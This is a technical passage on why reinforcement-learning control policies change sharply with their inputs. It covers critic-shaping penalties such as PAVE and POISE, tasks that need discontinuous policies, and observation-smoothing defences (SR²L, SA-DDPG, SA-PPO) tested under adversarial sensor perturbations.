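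MPR and VFC are meant to reduce M, and Curv is meant to keep μ away from zero. On trained critics, the MPR penalty was between 0.67 and 1.14 times the quantity it approximates. VFC was much less accurate for systems that move far in one step, such as Ant, where it was 3% of the linear estimate.

Reducing M alone can make the policy steeper, because the easiest way to stop the action gradient from changing is to flatten Q altogether. In the quadratic example, if a penalty lowers b from 1 to 0.5 but also lowers c from 1 to 0.05, M halves while the slope rises from 1 to 10. In the extreme case, a critic that does not depend on the action has M = 0 and no unique best action.

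The Curv term guards against this only partly. The average of vᵀQ_aa v is the sum of the curvatures, so a strong downward curve in one direction can offset an upward curve in another. If Q_aa has −3 for one motor, +1 for the other and zeros elsewhere, the sum is −2 and the penalty is zero, although Q has no peak there.

### Results with TD3 and SAC

The next table compares Lee and colleagues' unmodified TD3 runs with five PAVE runs per task. The last two columns give the share of visited states where Q curved downward in every direction at the chosen action.

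| Task | Smoothness score, TD3 | With PAVE | Return, TD3 | With PAVE | Curvature condition, TD3 | With PAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 1.809 | 0.541 | 227.8 | 264.5 | 35.2% | 84.2% |
| Pendulum | 1.590 | 0.351 | −168.7 | −167.6 | 46.6% | 99.5% |
| Reacher | 0.053 | 0.039 | −3.55 | −4.02 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Ant | 2.039 | 1.768 | 4,299 | 4,649 | 17.4% | 65.9% |
| Hopper | 2.715 | 0.950 | 3,056 | 3,305 | 25.9% | 85.6% |
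| Walker2d | 1.990 | 1.272 | 4,834 | 5,563 | 14.1% | 63.7% |

The score fell on every task, by about two thirds on Hopper but only 13% on Ant. The return fell only on Reacher, where the results also fit the theory poorly. PAVE raised the largest mixed derivative there from 16 to 26 and left the curvature condition almost unchanged, yet the score still improved.

*POISE* (2026), which introduces a successor to PAVE of the same name, retrained both versions with five new runs each and found similar gains. PAVE reduced the score by a factor of 2.2 on average, compared with about 2.5 in the original results. Its return on Reacher again fell slightly. Its return on Hopper averaged 2,840, compared with 3,595 for plain TD3, but with a large spread between runs.

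The ablations, which switch the penalties on and off, are less consistent. Lee and colleagues ran two on Walker2d, on different hardware:

| Penalties | Score, terms added one by one | Score, all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.990 | 1.828 |
| MPR | 1.841 | 1.754 |
| MPR and VFC | 1.497 | 2.095 |
| Curv | – | 1.650 |
| VFC and Curv | – | 1.918 |
| All three | 1.272 | 1.483 |

The combination of MPR and VFC, without Curv, improved the score by a quarter in one experiment and worsened it in the other. Because these results conflict, the differences may be mostly chance, though Lee and colleagues take the second result as confirmation that reducing M alone backfires. VFC with Curv also did worse than no penalty, which the bound gives no reason to expect.

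An ablation in *POISE* gives better evidence for the role of curvature. Penalising only the change in the action gradient, without accounting for curvature, left the score on Hopper at 2.79, compared with 2.65 for plain TD3. When increasing the curvature could also lower the penalty, the score fell to 0.51. The pattern was the same on LunarLander and Walker2d.

ASAP, Kwak and Hwang's penalty on the actor, did slightly better than PAVE with SAC. In one of Lee and colleagues' comparisons, PAVE had the lowest score on only two of the six tasks. On Ant, PAVE scored 1.604 and ASAP scored 1.148, though ASAP's average return was also lower, at 4,642 against 5,706. PAVE used SiLU networks in this comparison, while the other methods used ReLU networks. When *POISE* repeated the test with SiLU networks for every method, ASAP still scored lower than PAVE on five of the six tasks. On average, ASAP reduced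 the score by a factor of 1.4, PAVE by 1.3, and two other actor penalties by 1.2 and 1.3.

*POISE* attributes the smaller gains with SAC to how SAC trains its actor. The actor's target is a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the weight of the entropy bonus. The mean of this distribution changes continuously even where the greedy action jumps between peaks. However, this does not reduce steepness caused by a flat peak. For the quadratic critic, the target is a Gaussian with mean (b/c)s, which is exactly as steep as the greedy action.

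### Is the critic the cause?

Lee and colleagues call the critic's irregular shape the root cause of unstable policies, and say that penalties on the actor treat only the symptom. Their experiments support the weaker claim that the critic affects how much a policy oscillates, because PAVE changes only the critic's loss and the policies became smoother.

A policy can also become smoother without a better critic. On LunarLander, the actor penalty CAPS, from Mysore and colleagues, lowered the score from 1.81 to 0.70. But the critics trained with it had a larger M than those of plain TD3 (1,218 against 990) and met the curvature condition in fewer states (28% against 35%). Adding CAPS to PAVE did not improve the results further on this task, and Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that fixing the critic is enough.

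They also argue, correctly, that an actor cannot be smoother than the greedy policy without giving up some value. But the lost value can be small where the greedy policy is steep because Q is flat. In the example with c = 0.05, the greedy action at s = 0.1 is 2. An actor with half the slope outputs 1 and loses only 0.025 in Q.

The formula describes the greedy action, which the actor only approximates. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2024) shows that DDPG and TD3 actors can get stuck on a lower peak when Q has several. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) lists this as a general drawback of training an actor by gradient ascent. The formula still holds at a lower peak if the peak is strict and the actor follows it, but many actors are not close to any peak. *POISE* searched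 uphill from the actor's own action in plain TD3 critics and found that the peak was typically 1.07 away on Hopper and 1.25 away on Walker2d, where each motor's action runs from −1 to 1. PAVE reduced the distance to 0.37 on Hopper but only to 1.16 on Walker2d.

In the TD3 runs in *POISE*, 24% to 32% of actions were within 5% of a limit on four of the six tasks, although Lee and colleagues expect actions to reach their limits rarely.

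*POISE* also checked how often its own version of the conditions held. It required Q to curve downwards in every direction at the greedy action, the peak to lie inside the action limits, and the same peak to persist to the next step. For plain TD3, all three conditions held in 81% of states on Reacher, 25% on Pendulum and at most 9% on the other tasks. With PAVE, they held in 19% of states on LunarLander, 7% on Hopper and almost none on Walker2d. The Jacobian formula does not require the last condition, but the formula still cannot directly explain most of the improvement on Walker2d.

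The formula also does not predict the actor's behaviour especially well. Across 150 critics from plain TD3 and four earlier smoothing methods, *POISE* found an average rank correlation of 0.60 between how far the formula predicted the greedy action would move at each step and how far the actor's action moved. Ranking steps by the change in the action gradient alone, without dividing by the curvature, gave 0.64.

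The successor method makes the critic fit the theory more closely. Let u be the change in the action gradient when the state changes, measured at the old best action. The best action then moves by about (−Q_aa)⁻¹u, and keeping the old action costs about

½ uᵀ(−Q_aa)⁻¹u

For the quadratic critic, u is bε, which again gives b²ε²/(2c). The POISE method penalises a version of this quantity that stays positive where Q curves upwards. With TD3, it reduced the smoothness score by a factor of 5.9 on average, and on Walker2d the distance from the actor to the peak fell to 0.14. The return rose by 14% on Ant and fell by 11% on Hopper. These results use a penalty weight chosen for each task on the same runs that are reported. However, a single weight chosen beforehand gave a similar gain in smoothness, with a 26% lower return on Hopper.

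The actor's update was again unchanged, so this result is the strongest evidence that the critic can make a policy oscillate. It does not show that the critic is the only cause, or the main cause in every task.

### What happens under sensor noise

Adding noise to the readings tests sensitivity more directly than the smoothness score on clean runs does, because a steeper policy passes more of the noise on to its actions. Lee and colleagues found that PAVE's return on Walker2d stayed near 5,550 as the noise level rose from 0.01 to 0.1, and concluded that the method had largely decoupled the actions from input errors. The return is weak evidence for that conclusion, because plain TD3 also lost only about 1% of its return on Walker2d in the same test in *POISE*.

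The smoothness scores from that test do not support the conclusion either:

| Task | Policy | Score at noise 0.01 | Score at noise 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | TD3 | 1.89 | 2.72 | 0.83 |
| LunarLander | PAVE | 0.64 | 2.16 | 1.53 |
| LunarLander | POISE | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 2.72 | 3.56 | 0.84 |
| Hopper | PAVE | 1.10 | 1.56 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | POISE | 0.58 | 1.06 | 0.48 |
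| Walker2d | TD3 | 1.84 | 2.20 | 0.37 |
| Walker2d | PAVE | 1.49 | 1.89 | 0.40 |
| Walker2d | POISE | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

PAVE oscillated less than TD3 at both noise levels, but the extra noise raised its oscillation score almost twice as much as TD3's on LunarLander and about as much on Walker2d. On LunarLander, PAVE also lost 28% of its return between the two levels, while TD3 lost 18%. The increases in oscillation are only a rough measure of slope, because noise adds less to a signal that already oscillates strongly and barely changes actions that are at their limits. Still, PAVE's advantage on these two tasks probably comes more from calmer motion than from a smaller input gradient. On Hopper, both methods appear to have reduced the policy's sensitivity to noise.

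Neither paper measured the actor's Jacobian, and a smoother critic cannot correct all of it. In the earlier example with two sensors that always agree, PAVE's random noise ξ would make the simulated readings disagree, so PAVE could flatten the critic in a direction the data doesn't cover. But the actor's update still uses only recorded observations, in which the readings are equal. With plain gradient descent, the linear actor's response to opposite errors in the two sensors therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, even with a perfect critic.

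## Do some tasks need a policy that changes sharply?

Removing the narrow spikes and off-data slopes described earlier need not reduce a policy's return. In some tasks, though, the best policy jumps from one action to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### An obstacle straight ahead

Suppose a vehicle approaches an obstacle centred at 0, from a sideways position y between −1 and 1. It makes one steering choice a, also between −1 and 1, and passes the obstacle at position y + a. Its return is

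Q(y, a) = −((y + a)² − 1)² − 0.1a²

The first term is zero if the vehicle passes at 1 or −1 and lowers the return by 1 if it hits the middle of the obstacle. The second term is a small penalty for steering. Both the motion and the return are smooth functions.

At y = 0, Q has two equally high peaks, at a = 0.975 (right) and a = −0.975 (left). The right peak is higher by about 0.4y when y is slightly positive, and the left peak is higher when y is slightly negative. The best action therefore jumps by 1.95 as y passes zero. The Jacobian formula from the previous section does not include this jump. It gives a slope of about −0.97 on both sides.

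The same happens whenever two separate peaks change rank. Let a₁(s) and a₂(s) be their positions, and let

D(s) = Q(s, a₁(s)) − Q(s, a₂(s))

Where D changes sign, the best action jumps the full distance from one peak to the other. D can pass through zero smoothly, so this jump can occur even when Q is smooth.

Every continuous policy for this vehicle has a start from which it hits the middle of the obstacle. From y = −1 the vehicle cannot get to the right of centre, and from y = 1 it cannot get to the left. If the action varies continuously with y, so does the passing position, and it must therefore be 0 for some start in between. With stronger steering, the vehicle could always pass on the right. That policy is continuous, and its average cost is only about 0.1 higher than with the jump if the starts are evenly spread, so the jump would give much less benefit.

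Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, illustrates the general case with a dog that must get around an obstacle to reach a cat. The starting points from which a continuous controller reaches its target form a region without holes, but the obstacle leaves a hole in the space, so the controller must fail from some starting points. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) notes that each obstacle creates at least one point where a continuous controller can get stuck.

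A network trained on optimal paths can smooth out a jump between them. In *Discontinuity-Sensitive Optimal Control Learning by Mixture of Experts* (2018), a quadcopter's best path switches from above an obstacle to below it as the starting height changes. A single network predicted a path that violated the safety constraint. Paths from a set of networks, each for one type of path, violated it much less, although some still grazed the obstacle.

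### Coming to rest in the least time

Take a mass of 1 kg on a frictionless track, with position x, velocity v and a motor force u of at most 1 N. The task is to bring it to rest at x = 0 as quickly as possible. The best policy pushes at full force towards the target and then brakes at full force. Braking must start when the stopping distance, v²/2, equals the remaining distance, which gives

u = −1 if x + ½v|v| > 0, and u = +1 if x + ½v|v| < 0

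From rest at 1 m, the mass accelerates for one second and brakes for one second.

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) derives this kind of switching from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard condition for optimal control. If the motion depends linearly on the action and the reward does not penalize the action, the action a affects the future return through a term b·a, where b depends on the state. The best action is +1 when b is positive and −1 when b is negative. When b = 0, every action is equally good to first order, whereas at the obstacle the two best actions have worse ones between them.

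If the objective is b·a, subtracting a penalty of c·a² makes the best action b/(2c), clipped to the action limits. This action varies continuously with the state if b does, but it can still change steeply when c is small. For example, if b rises by 1 per unit of the state and c = 0.01, the action has a slope of 50 between the limits. The pendulum's reward includes a torque penalty of only 0.001u², which probably does little to discourage sharp switching.

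Many standard test problems have no penalty on actions. Seyde and colleagues trained four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, with policies that could choose only the largest or smallest value of each action. These policies generally did about as well as ordinary Gaussian ones. The Gaussian policies also mostly used extreme actions in three tasks: spinning an object with a finger, walking on two legs and running on four. When balancing a pole on a cart, where the reward favours small actions, the Gaussian policies switched between extremes while swinging the pole up, then used forces near zero.

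These results show that extreme actions are enough for a good score on many of these tasks. Because none of the experiments limited the policy's slope, we can't tell from them whether a gentler policy would score worse.

### Contact and impact

When a robot's foot touches the ground, the forces on its body change suddenly. *Nonsmooth optimal value and policy functions in mechanical systems* (Banjanin and Burden, 2017) uses a simulated two-legged robot to study how this affects optimal policies.

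In one manoeuvre, the robot starts a jump with both feet on the ground. The policy chooses a constant body torque based on the body's starting tilt, and the cost is a smooth function of the torque and the tilt at the top of the jump. The body's tilt determines which foot leaves the ground first. The leg forces change at that moment and delay the other foot's takeoff, so two almost equal starting tilts can lead to quite different jumps. The optimal torque is discontinuous in the starting tilt.

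In the landing manoeuvre, the outcome and the optimal policy both have a kink but no jump. Unlike a function with a jump, a function with a kink can have a moderate Lipschitz constant, so contact doesn't always require a very steep policy.

Both irregularities arise when two feet touch down or leave the ground at the same time. Under mild conditions, the states that lead to this have zero volume. Banjanin and Burden still warn against ignoring them, because the number of smooth pieces can grow as fast as (n!)^k for n contacts over k periods of a repeated movement. Four feet and three strides give up to 13,824 pieces in the same state space, so a walking robot may often be close to a boundary between pieces. Friction and grazing contacts can add further jumps and kinks.

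### A continuous value with a discontinuous policy

In the obstacle example, the best achievable return is about −0.1(1 − |y|)². It has a kink at y = 0 but no jump, because the two sides are equally good there. In general, the maximum of a continuous Q over a closed and bounded set of actions is continuous, even where the maximizing action jumps.

The value function of the least-time problem is also continuous, but it is not Lipschitz. From rest at distance x, the shortest time is 2√x, whose slope grows without limit as x approaches zero. If the mass that starts at 1 m brakes 0.01 s late, it overshoots by 0.02 m and takes another 0.28 s to come back. The manoeuvre takes 2.30 s in total instead of 2 s.

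This is an example of Hölder continuity, which means that the values at two states differ by at most a constant times d^β, where d is the distance between the states and β is at most 1. *Construction of the Minimum Time Function for Linear Systems* (2018) gives β = ½ for the mass on a track. *Regularity of the minimum time and of viscosity solutions* (2019) gives a more general condition with β = 1/k, where k is larger if the system needs more complicated combinations of movements to go in some directions.

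With discounting, the value's continuity depends on how fast nearby states drift apart. Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, study a fixed policy in a bounded state space. Suppose the reward is Lipschitz and each step multiplies the distance between two states by at most L. The policy's value is then

- Lipschitz if L < 1/γ
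- Hölder with any β below 1 if L = 1/γ
- Hölder with β = ln(1/γ)/ln L if L > 1/γ

At γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 1.01, and an L of 1.1 lowers the guaranteed β to 0.11. Harder and Peitz also give a system with smooth dynamics and a linear reward whose value function is nowhere differentiable. They prove that adding a little Gaussian noise to the state at each step makes such value functions differentiable.

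A policy that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant L, but the optimal value function can still be Lipschitz. Cho and Kim (2024) state such a result for continuous time in *On the Stability of Lipschitz Continuous Control Problems*. It requires bounded, Lipschitz dynamics and rewards, and a discount rate above the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The value function is Lipschitz because the best sequence of actions from one state works almost as well from a neighbouring one. This argument compares the same actions from both states, so it does not limit how sharply the policy responds to changes in its input.

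### How close can a gentler policy come?

Pradhan and Yüksel (2024), in *Near Optimality of Lipschitz and Smooth Policies in Controlled Diffusions*, prove that a Lipschitz policy can come as close to the optimal cost as desired. A controlled diffusion is a system that moves in continuous time under the combined effect of an action and random noise:

dX = b(X, U) dt + σ(X) dW

Here X is the state, U the action and W the source of noise. The drift b and the noise strength σ must be locally Lipschitz in the state and must not grow too fast. The noise must act in every direction of the state space. The result covers total costs over a fixed period, discounted costs, costs up to the exit from a region and, with a further assumption, long-run average costs.

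The proof first replaces the optimal policy with a continuous one that differs from it only on a very small set of states. Noise keeps the system from staying in that set for long, so the changed actions have little effect on the cost. The proof then averages the continuous policy's action over a small radius η around each state, which makes the policy Lipschitz.

Mechanical systems often fail the noise condition. For the mass on a track, random forces change the velocity directly but the position only through the velocity, so the noise does not act in every direction. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this example, although a similar result may still hold.

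The theorem also gives no bound on the Lipschitz constant. As η shrinks, the slope at a jump grows roughly in proportion to 1/η, and the proof does not determine how small η must be for a given loss. In the obstacle example this is easy to calculate. Replace the jump by a straight ramp of slope L and spread the starts evenly from −1 to 1:

| Slope of the ramp | Average loss of return | Loss from the worst start |
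|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.9 |

Cutting the average loss tenfold requires a slope about ten times as steep. Even with the steeper slope, the worst start leads into the middle of the obstacle. If that start is rare, the collision barely lowers the average return.

The same exception applies to navigation controllers. *Real-Time Sensor-Based Feedback Control for Obstacle Avoidance in Unknown Environments* (2024) presents a controller with smooth transitions that reaches the goal from almost every starting position if the obstacles are rounded enough. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) explains that a continuous controller that depends only on the current state cannot reach the goal from every starting position, but one that switches between at least two avoidance modes can.

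In their work on "Lipschitz continuous control", Cho and Kim instead limit how fast the action may change over time. As they relax this limit, the optimal value approaches the optimal value without it. As with the smoothness score, a slowly changing action does not imply that the policy has a small Jacobian.

### What to do when the readings are noisy

Noisy readings may not show which side of a boundary the state is on. The best policy then chooses the action with the highest expected return given its belief, the probability of each possible state. How the noise changes the policy depends on the shape of Q.

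Suppose the best action is +1 on one side of a boundary and −1 on the other, and the loss is the squared distance from the best action. Suppose also that the sensor's reading r of the position has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, and that all positions are equally likely beforehand. The best response to r is then the average of the two actions, weighted by the probability that each is correct given r. This turns the jump into a smooth curve with a slope of about 0.8/σ at the boundary. The slope is about 8 at σ = 0.1, and smaller if the sensor is noisier.

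Averaging does not always smooth the policy. If Q is linear in the action, its average over the possible states is linear too, so the best action still jumps between limits. In the obstacle example, Q still has two peaks after averaging with σ = 0.1, and the middle action is still the worst choice near the centre.

There, one wrong reading lowers the return only slightly if the vehicle keeps to its choice; the danger comes from choosing again at every step. If y is 0.02 but the sensor reads −0.02, and the vehicle keeps to its choice, the action changes by 1.91 but the return falls by only 0.013.

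de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, demonstrate this with a DQN policy for a vehicle that moves forward at constant speed. It learned to pass the obstacle on whichever side the vehicle was already on. With position errors of up to 0.1, the vehicle cleared the obstacle from starts 0.15 to either side. From the centre line, the noise kept reversing its choice and it crashed. A PPO policy that moved a point around a circle got stuck opposite its target for the same reason.

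Their remedy adds one bit of memory, which records the policy in use. They train two policies, one for each side, on regions that overlap around the boundary. The controller keeps using its current policy until the reading leaves that policy's region. If the overlap is wider than the noise, a reading error near the boundary can no longer reverse the choice. In both examples, the new controller reached the target under the same noise that had made the original policy fail. Neither policy has to learn the jump. Sontag describes a similar remedy that needs no second policy, in which the controller keeps its chosen direction for a minimum time before taking another reading.

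Sontag also gives a theorem showing that a controller without such a delay can withstand small sensor errors exactly when there is a continuously differentiable control-Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that some available action can always reduce. If the motion is also linear in the action, any jumping controller that withstands small errors can be replaced by one that is locally Lipschitz everywhere except perhaps at the target. When the only goal is to reach the target, a jump in such a system is therefore either unnecessary or vulnerable to small sensor errors. The theorem does not cover how quickly or efficiently the controller reaches the target. For example, a linear rule can also bring the mass on the track to rest, but more slowly than full-force switching.

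Randomisation is another option. Reisinger and Zhang (2020), in *Regularity and stability of feedback relaxed controls*, study diffusions with a finite set of actions. The optimal policy can be very irregular, and where two actions are almost equally good, small changes in the model can alter it greatly. Adding a reward for exploration, such as entropy, makes the action probabilities Hölder continuous in the state. The resulting loss of value shrinks in proportion to the weight on this reward. Their stability results concern errors in the model, so they don't directly cover sensor errors.

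If the vehicle in the obstacle example chooses between the two peaks at random, with an entropy weight of 0.01, its probability of passing on the right changes by at most about 10 percentage points for each 0.01 of sideways movement. The expected loss is at most 0.003 from any start, compared with 0.9 for the worst start under a ramp. But the vehicle must pick a side once and keep to it. If it uses the mean action instead, as many deployed policies do, it drives into the obstacle when it starts on the centre line.

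### Telling useful steepness from useless steepness

Steepness increases return if and only if every gentler policy scores lower under the conditions in which the controller will work. In the earlier two-sensor example, the slope of 50 does not increase return, but the jump at the obstacle does, at least when the readings are exact.

Seyde and colleagues tested whether their trained Gaussian policies needed intermediate actions by training a student restricted to extreme actions to copy each policy. The student acted in the environment while the original policy supplied the correct actions. The students did well on every task except the humanoid. A similar experiment could test whether steepness is useful by limiting the student's Lipschitz constant instead of its actions and comparing returns at several limits.

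If the return hardly changes as the limit on the student's steepness falls, the original policy's steepness added little to its return. A lower return is harder to interpret, because the student may simply have learned badly. Training a student without the limit shows how much return is lost through copying alone. Further reinforcement learning under the limit is also necessary, since the best policy within the limit may not resemble the original at all. In the obstacle task with stronger steering, a student that copies the jump as closely as the limit allows hits the obstacle from some starts, while one that always passes on the right does not.

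A simulator can also test whether a task needs the policy to change sharply at a particular place. Two runs start from the same state, one with the original policy and one with a locally averaged version that stays in use for the whole manoeuvre. In the obstacle example, averaging left and right near the centre would cause a collision, showing that the jump matters. Swapping left for right would miss this, because either turn avoids the obstacle. The test should cover the worst starting states as well as the average, for the reason given in the ramp example. Input directions that lead away from the data need no such test if the readings are exact.

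Penalising large or changing actions during training is a less reliable test, because the penalties can also make a policy explore less. Seyde and colleagues found that such penalties made a four-legged robot's actions smaller and smoother but could lower its return under the original reward, perhaps because some of the lost sharpness was useful. In tasks with rare rewards, the reduced exploration sometimes kept Gaussian policies from learning at all.

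Every comparison should be repeated with realistic sensor errors, because a jump that raises return with exact readings may lower it with noisy ones. The difference may be small in simulation, where Seyde and colleagues found that policies restricted to extreme actions did about as well as Gaussian ones when readings were noisy, delayed, stuck or missing. On a real robot, the gentler policy could be the better choice even at the same return, because of the motor wear mentioned earlier.

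## What do penalties on nearby observations achieve?

A smoothness penalty limits how steeply the policy's action changes with the observation, which the return does not do. It takes the difference between the policy's actions at a training observation s and a nearby observation s + δ, multiplies it by a weight λ, and adds the result to the actor's loss. Methods differ in how they choose δ and how they measure the difference.

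### Random errors and the Jacobian

Suppose each component of δ is an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and variance σ². To first order the action changes by Jδ. Squaring this gives products δᵢδⱼ, which average σ² when i = j and zero otherwise, so

E‖μ(s + δ) − μ(s)‖² ≈ σ²‖J‖_F²

where ‖J‖_F², the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries of J. The derivation uses only the errors' mean and variance, so it also holds for uniform noise.

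Measurements by Ahn and colleagues agree with the formula. They recorded half the mean squared change in the action under uniform noise. For one set of smoothed PPO policies on Hopper, this value was 1.04, 4.16 and 16.47 (in units of 0.0001) at noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The formula predicts a factor of 4 for each doubling of the noise level, and the measured factors were 4.00 and 3.96. Steeper policies would probably fit less well.

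In the earlier example with two sensors that always agree, J = (k, −(k − 1)), so ‖J‖_F² = k² + (k − 1)², which is 4,901 at k = 50, 1 at k = 1 and 0.5 at k = 0.5. All these policies earn the same return, so with even a tiny penalty, the best one is k = 0.5, which averages the two sensors. In the linear model, the return's gradient left the difference between the two weights unchanged, but the penalty's gradient shrinks it at every step.

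### Four ways to penalise sensitivity

The simplest method is to add noise to the observations during training and keep the usual objective. If the critic receives the true state and the policy is close to the best action, a change Δa lowers Q by (c/2)(Δa)², where c is the curvature of Q with respect to the action. For a one-dimensional action, the average loss is (c/2)σ²‖J‖_F², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and J is the policy's Jacobian with respect to the observation. Noise therefore acts as a Jacobian penalty whose weight scales with c, which depends on the task, so it has little effect where Q is flat.

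A finite-difference penalty adds the squared change in action caused by a random δ to the loss. A direct gradient penalty computes J and penalises its size. A worst-case penalty searches for the δ within a budget that changes the action most.

| Method | Penalty to first order | Extra work per update |
|---|---|---|
| Observation noise, one action | (c/2)σ²‖J‖_F² | Almost none |
| Random finite difference | σ²‖J‖_F² | One more pass through the policy |
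| Direct gradient penalty | ‖J‖_F² | Second derivatives |
| Worst case, ℓ2 budget | ε²σ₁² | A search for each state |
| Worst case, ℓ∞ budget, one action | ε²(sum of absolute slopes)² | A search for each state |

Here σ₁ is the largest singular value of J. When the action has one dimension, σ₁ equals ‖J‖_F, so the second, third and fourth rows are the same penalty with different weights, as long as the linear estimate holds.

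With several actions, Frobenius and worst-case penalties differ. In the earlier two-motor example, the squared singular values are 8 and 2. A Frobenius penalty reduces both, while a worst-case penalty reduces only the larger one until the two are equal. The choice of norm also matters. In the two-sensor example, the absolute slopes add up to 1 for every k from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ penalty does not favor averaging the sensors over relying on one.

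The methods also behave differently when a policy has ripples or jumps. The rippled pendulum rule −8θ + 0.001 sin(8,000θ) has a Jacobian of zero at θ = 0, so a direct gradient penalty there is zero. A finite-difference penalty with σ = 0.01 rad averages 0.0064 at the same point, which correctly reflects a typical torque change of 0.08 N m. By contrast, a faster ripple of 0.001 sin(100,000θ) adds about 5,000 to the average squared slope while hardly changing the torque, so a direct penalty would mostly penalize the ripple.

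At the obstacle from the previous section, the best action jumps by 1.95. If a ramp of slope L replaces the jump, the direct penalty grows in proportion to L. With σ = 0.01, the finite-difference penalty for the jump never exceeds about 0.015, however steep the ramp is. A policy can therefore keep a valuable jump under the finite-difference penalty while incurring only a bounded penalty.

### SR²L, step by step

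SR²L (smooth regularised reinforcement learning), the method of Shen and colleagues, uses a worst-case penalty. For a deterministic policy it is the average over states of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖μ(s) − μ(s + δ)‖²

The version that smooths a DDPG actor works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of stored states.
2. For each state, pick a random starting error δ within the budget.
3. Improve δ by projected gradient ascent on the squared action change, with ten steps of length 0.2ε in the experiments.
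4. Hold the errors fixed and update the actor's weights to lower −Q(s, μ(s)) + λ‖μ(s) − μ(s + δ)‖².

The random start in step 2 is necessary because the gradient of the squared difference at an observation ŝ is 2J(ŝ)ᵀ(μ(ŝ) − μ(s)), which is zero at ŝ = s. A search that starts at s therefore never moves, however steep the policy is.

A second version instead penalises the critic for the squared change in Q(s, a) when only s changes. This smooths the policy less directly, because adding a function of the state alone to Q can raise the penalty a lot without changing the greedy action.

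Shen and colleagues trained ten policies per setting and found that the penalty gave higher average returns than plain TRPO and DDPG. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, returns also fell more slowly as the observation errors grew, whether the errors were random or found by a ten-step search. Like the search used in training, that search maximises the change in the action, so the test shows little about other attacks. In the earlier Walker2d tests, other attacks did far more damage than this kind.

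### SA-DDPG

Zhang and colleagues derived a similar penalty from their bound on lost value. For a deterministic policy, the total variation distance in that bound is 1 whenever the action changes at all, so it provides no gradient for training.

SA-DDPG (state-adversarial DDPG) therefore uses the policy with added Gaussian noise from the same analysis. For small changes, its distance is proportional to ‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖ divided by the noise's standard deviation. The penalty for a batch is

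λ × the sum over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖μ(s) − μ(ŝ)‖₂

The standard deviation only rescales λ, so the penalty doesn't require noise during training. However, the bound applies only to a policy that adds the noise when it acts, and gives no guarantee, even a loose one, for a controller that outputs μ(s) exactly.

Unlike SR²L, this formula doesn't square the distance. Reducing a slope from 10 to 9 lowers the unsquared penalty as much as reducing one from 1 to 0, but it lowers a squared penalty 19 times as much. Squaring therefore concentrates the smoothing where the policy is steepest. The unsquared distance has a kink at ŝ = s, like |x| at zero, so a search has no direction to follow there either.

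Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to handle the maximisation. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts at s and adds random noise to each step, which moves the search away from the starting point. They used five steps for DDPG. If the search misses the largest change, training may not reduce it. Convex relaxation instead replaces each activation function with a simpler region that contains it. This gives an upper bound on the largest change, and lowering that bound limits the true maximum at the sampled states.

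DDPG runs without the penalty for the first million steps, which lets the policy learn the task before the penalty restricts it. The budget then rises from zero to its full value over half a million steps and stays there for another half a million.

The table gives the results from 2020. "Attacked" is the lowest score under five attacks, and each entry comes from the agent with the median result among 11 training runs.

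| Task | Trained on attacks: attacked | SGLD: exact | SGLD: attacked | Relaxation: exact | Relaxation: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 31 | 2,186 | 2,007 | 2,254 | 1,820 |
| Hopper | 41 | 3,068 | 1,609 | 3,128 | 1,202 |
| Inverted pendulum | 39 | 1,000 | 423 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −25.8 | −5.4 | −12.1 | −5.2 | −12.4 |
| Walker2d | 837 | 3,318 | 1,210 | 4,540 | 1,986 |

The first column shows scores for adversarial training, in which DDPG learned from attacked observations on half of its steps. Under attack on Ant and Hopper, it scored even lower than the unprotected agents, which scored 142 and 606. SA-DDPG scored far higher, although its scores under attack varied by several hundred points between episodes.

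Adversarial training may have failed partly because the policy never learned the task properly. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO in the same way on Hopper, it scored 174 with exact readings, while plain PPO scored 3,168. Attacking at every training step lowered the score to 6. The attacks used in training were also weak.

### Under stronger attackers

A year later, stronger attacks lowered the scores of penalised policies too. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker with PPO against each finished policy. They tested SA-PPO, the PPO counterpart of SA-DDPG. The last two columns show results for a method that combines the penalty with a learned attacker during training.

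| Robot | PPO: exact | SA-PPO: exact | SA-PPO: earlier attacks | SA-PPO: learned attacker | Combined: exact | Combined: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 3,291 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 | 3,842 | 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | 5,359 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

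The learned attacker reduced SA-PPO's remaining score by about a quarter on Ant and a fifth on Walker2d, but by much less on the other two robots. SA-PPO still scored far higher than plain PPO, which fell to −872 on Ant and −660 on HalfCheetah. The penalty therefore did protect the policy, although less than it had appeared to under the earlier attacks. The SA-DDPG scores of 2,007 and 1,609 are likewise upper limits on those policies' scores under the worst possible attack.

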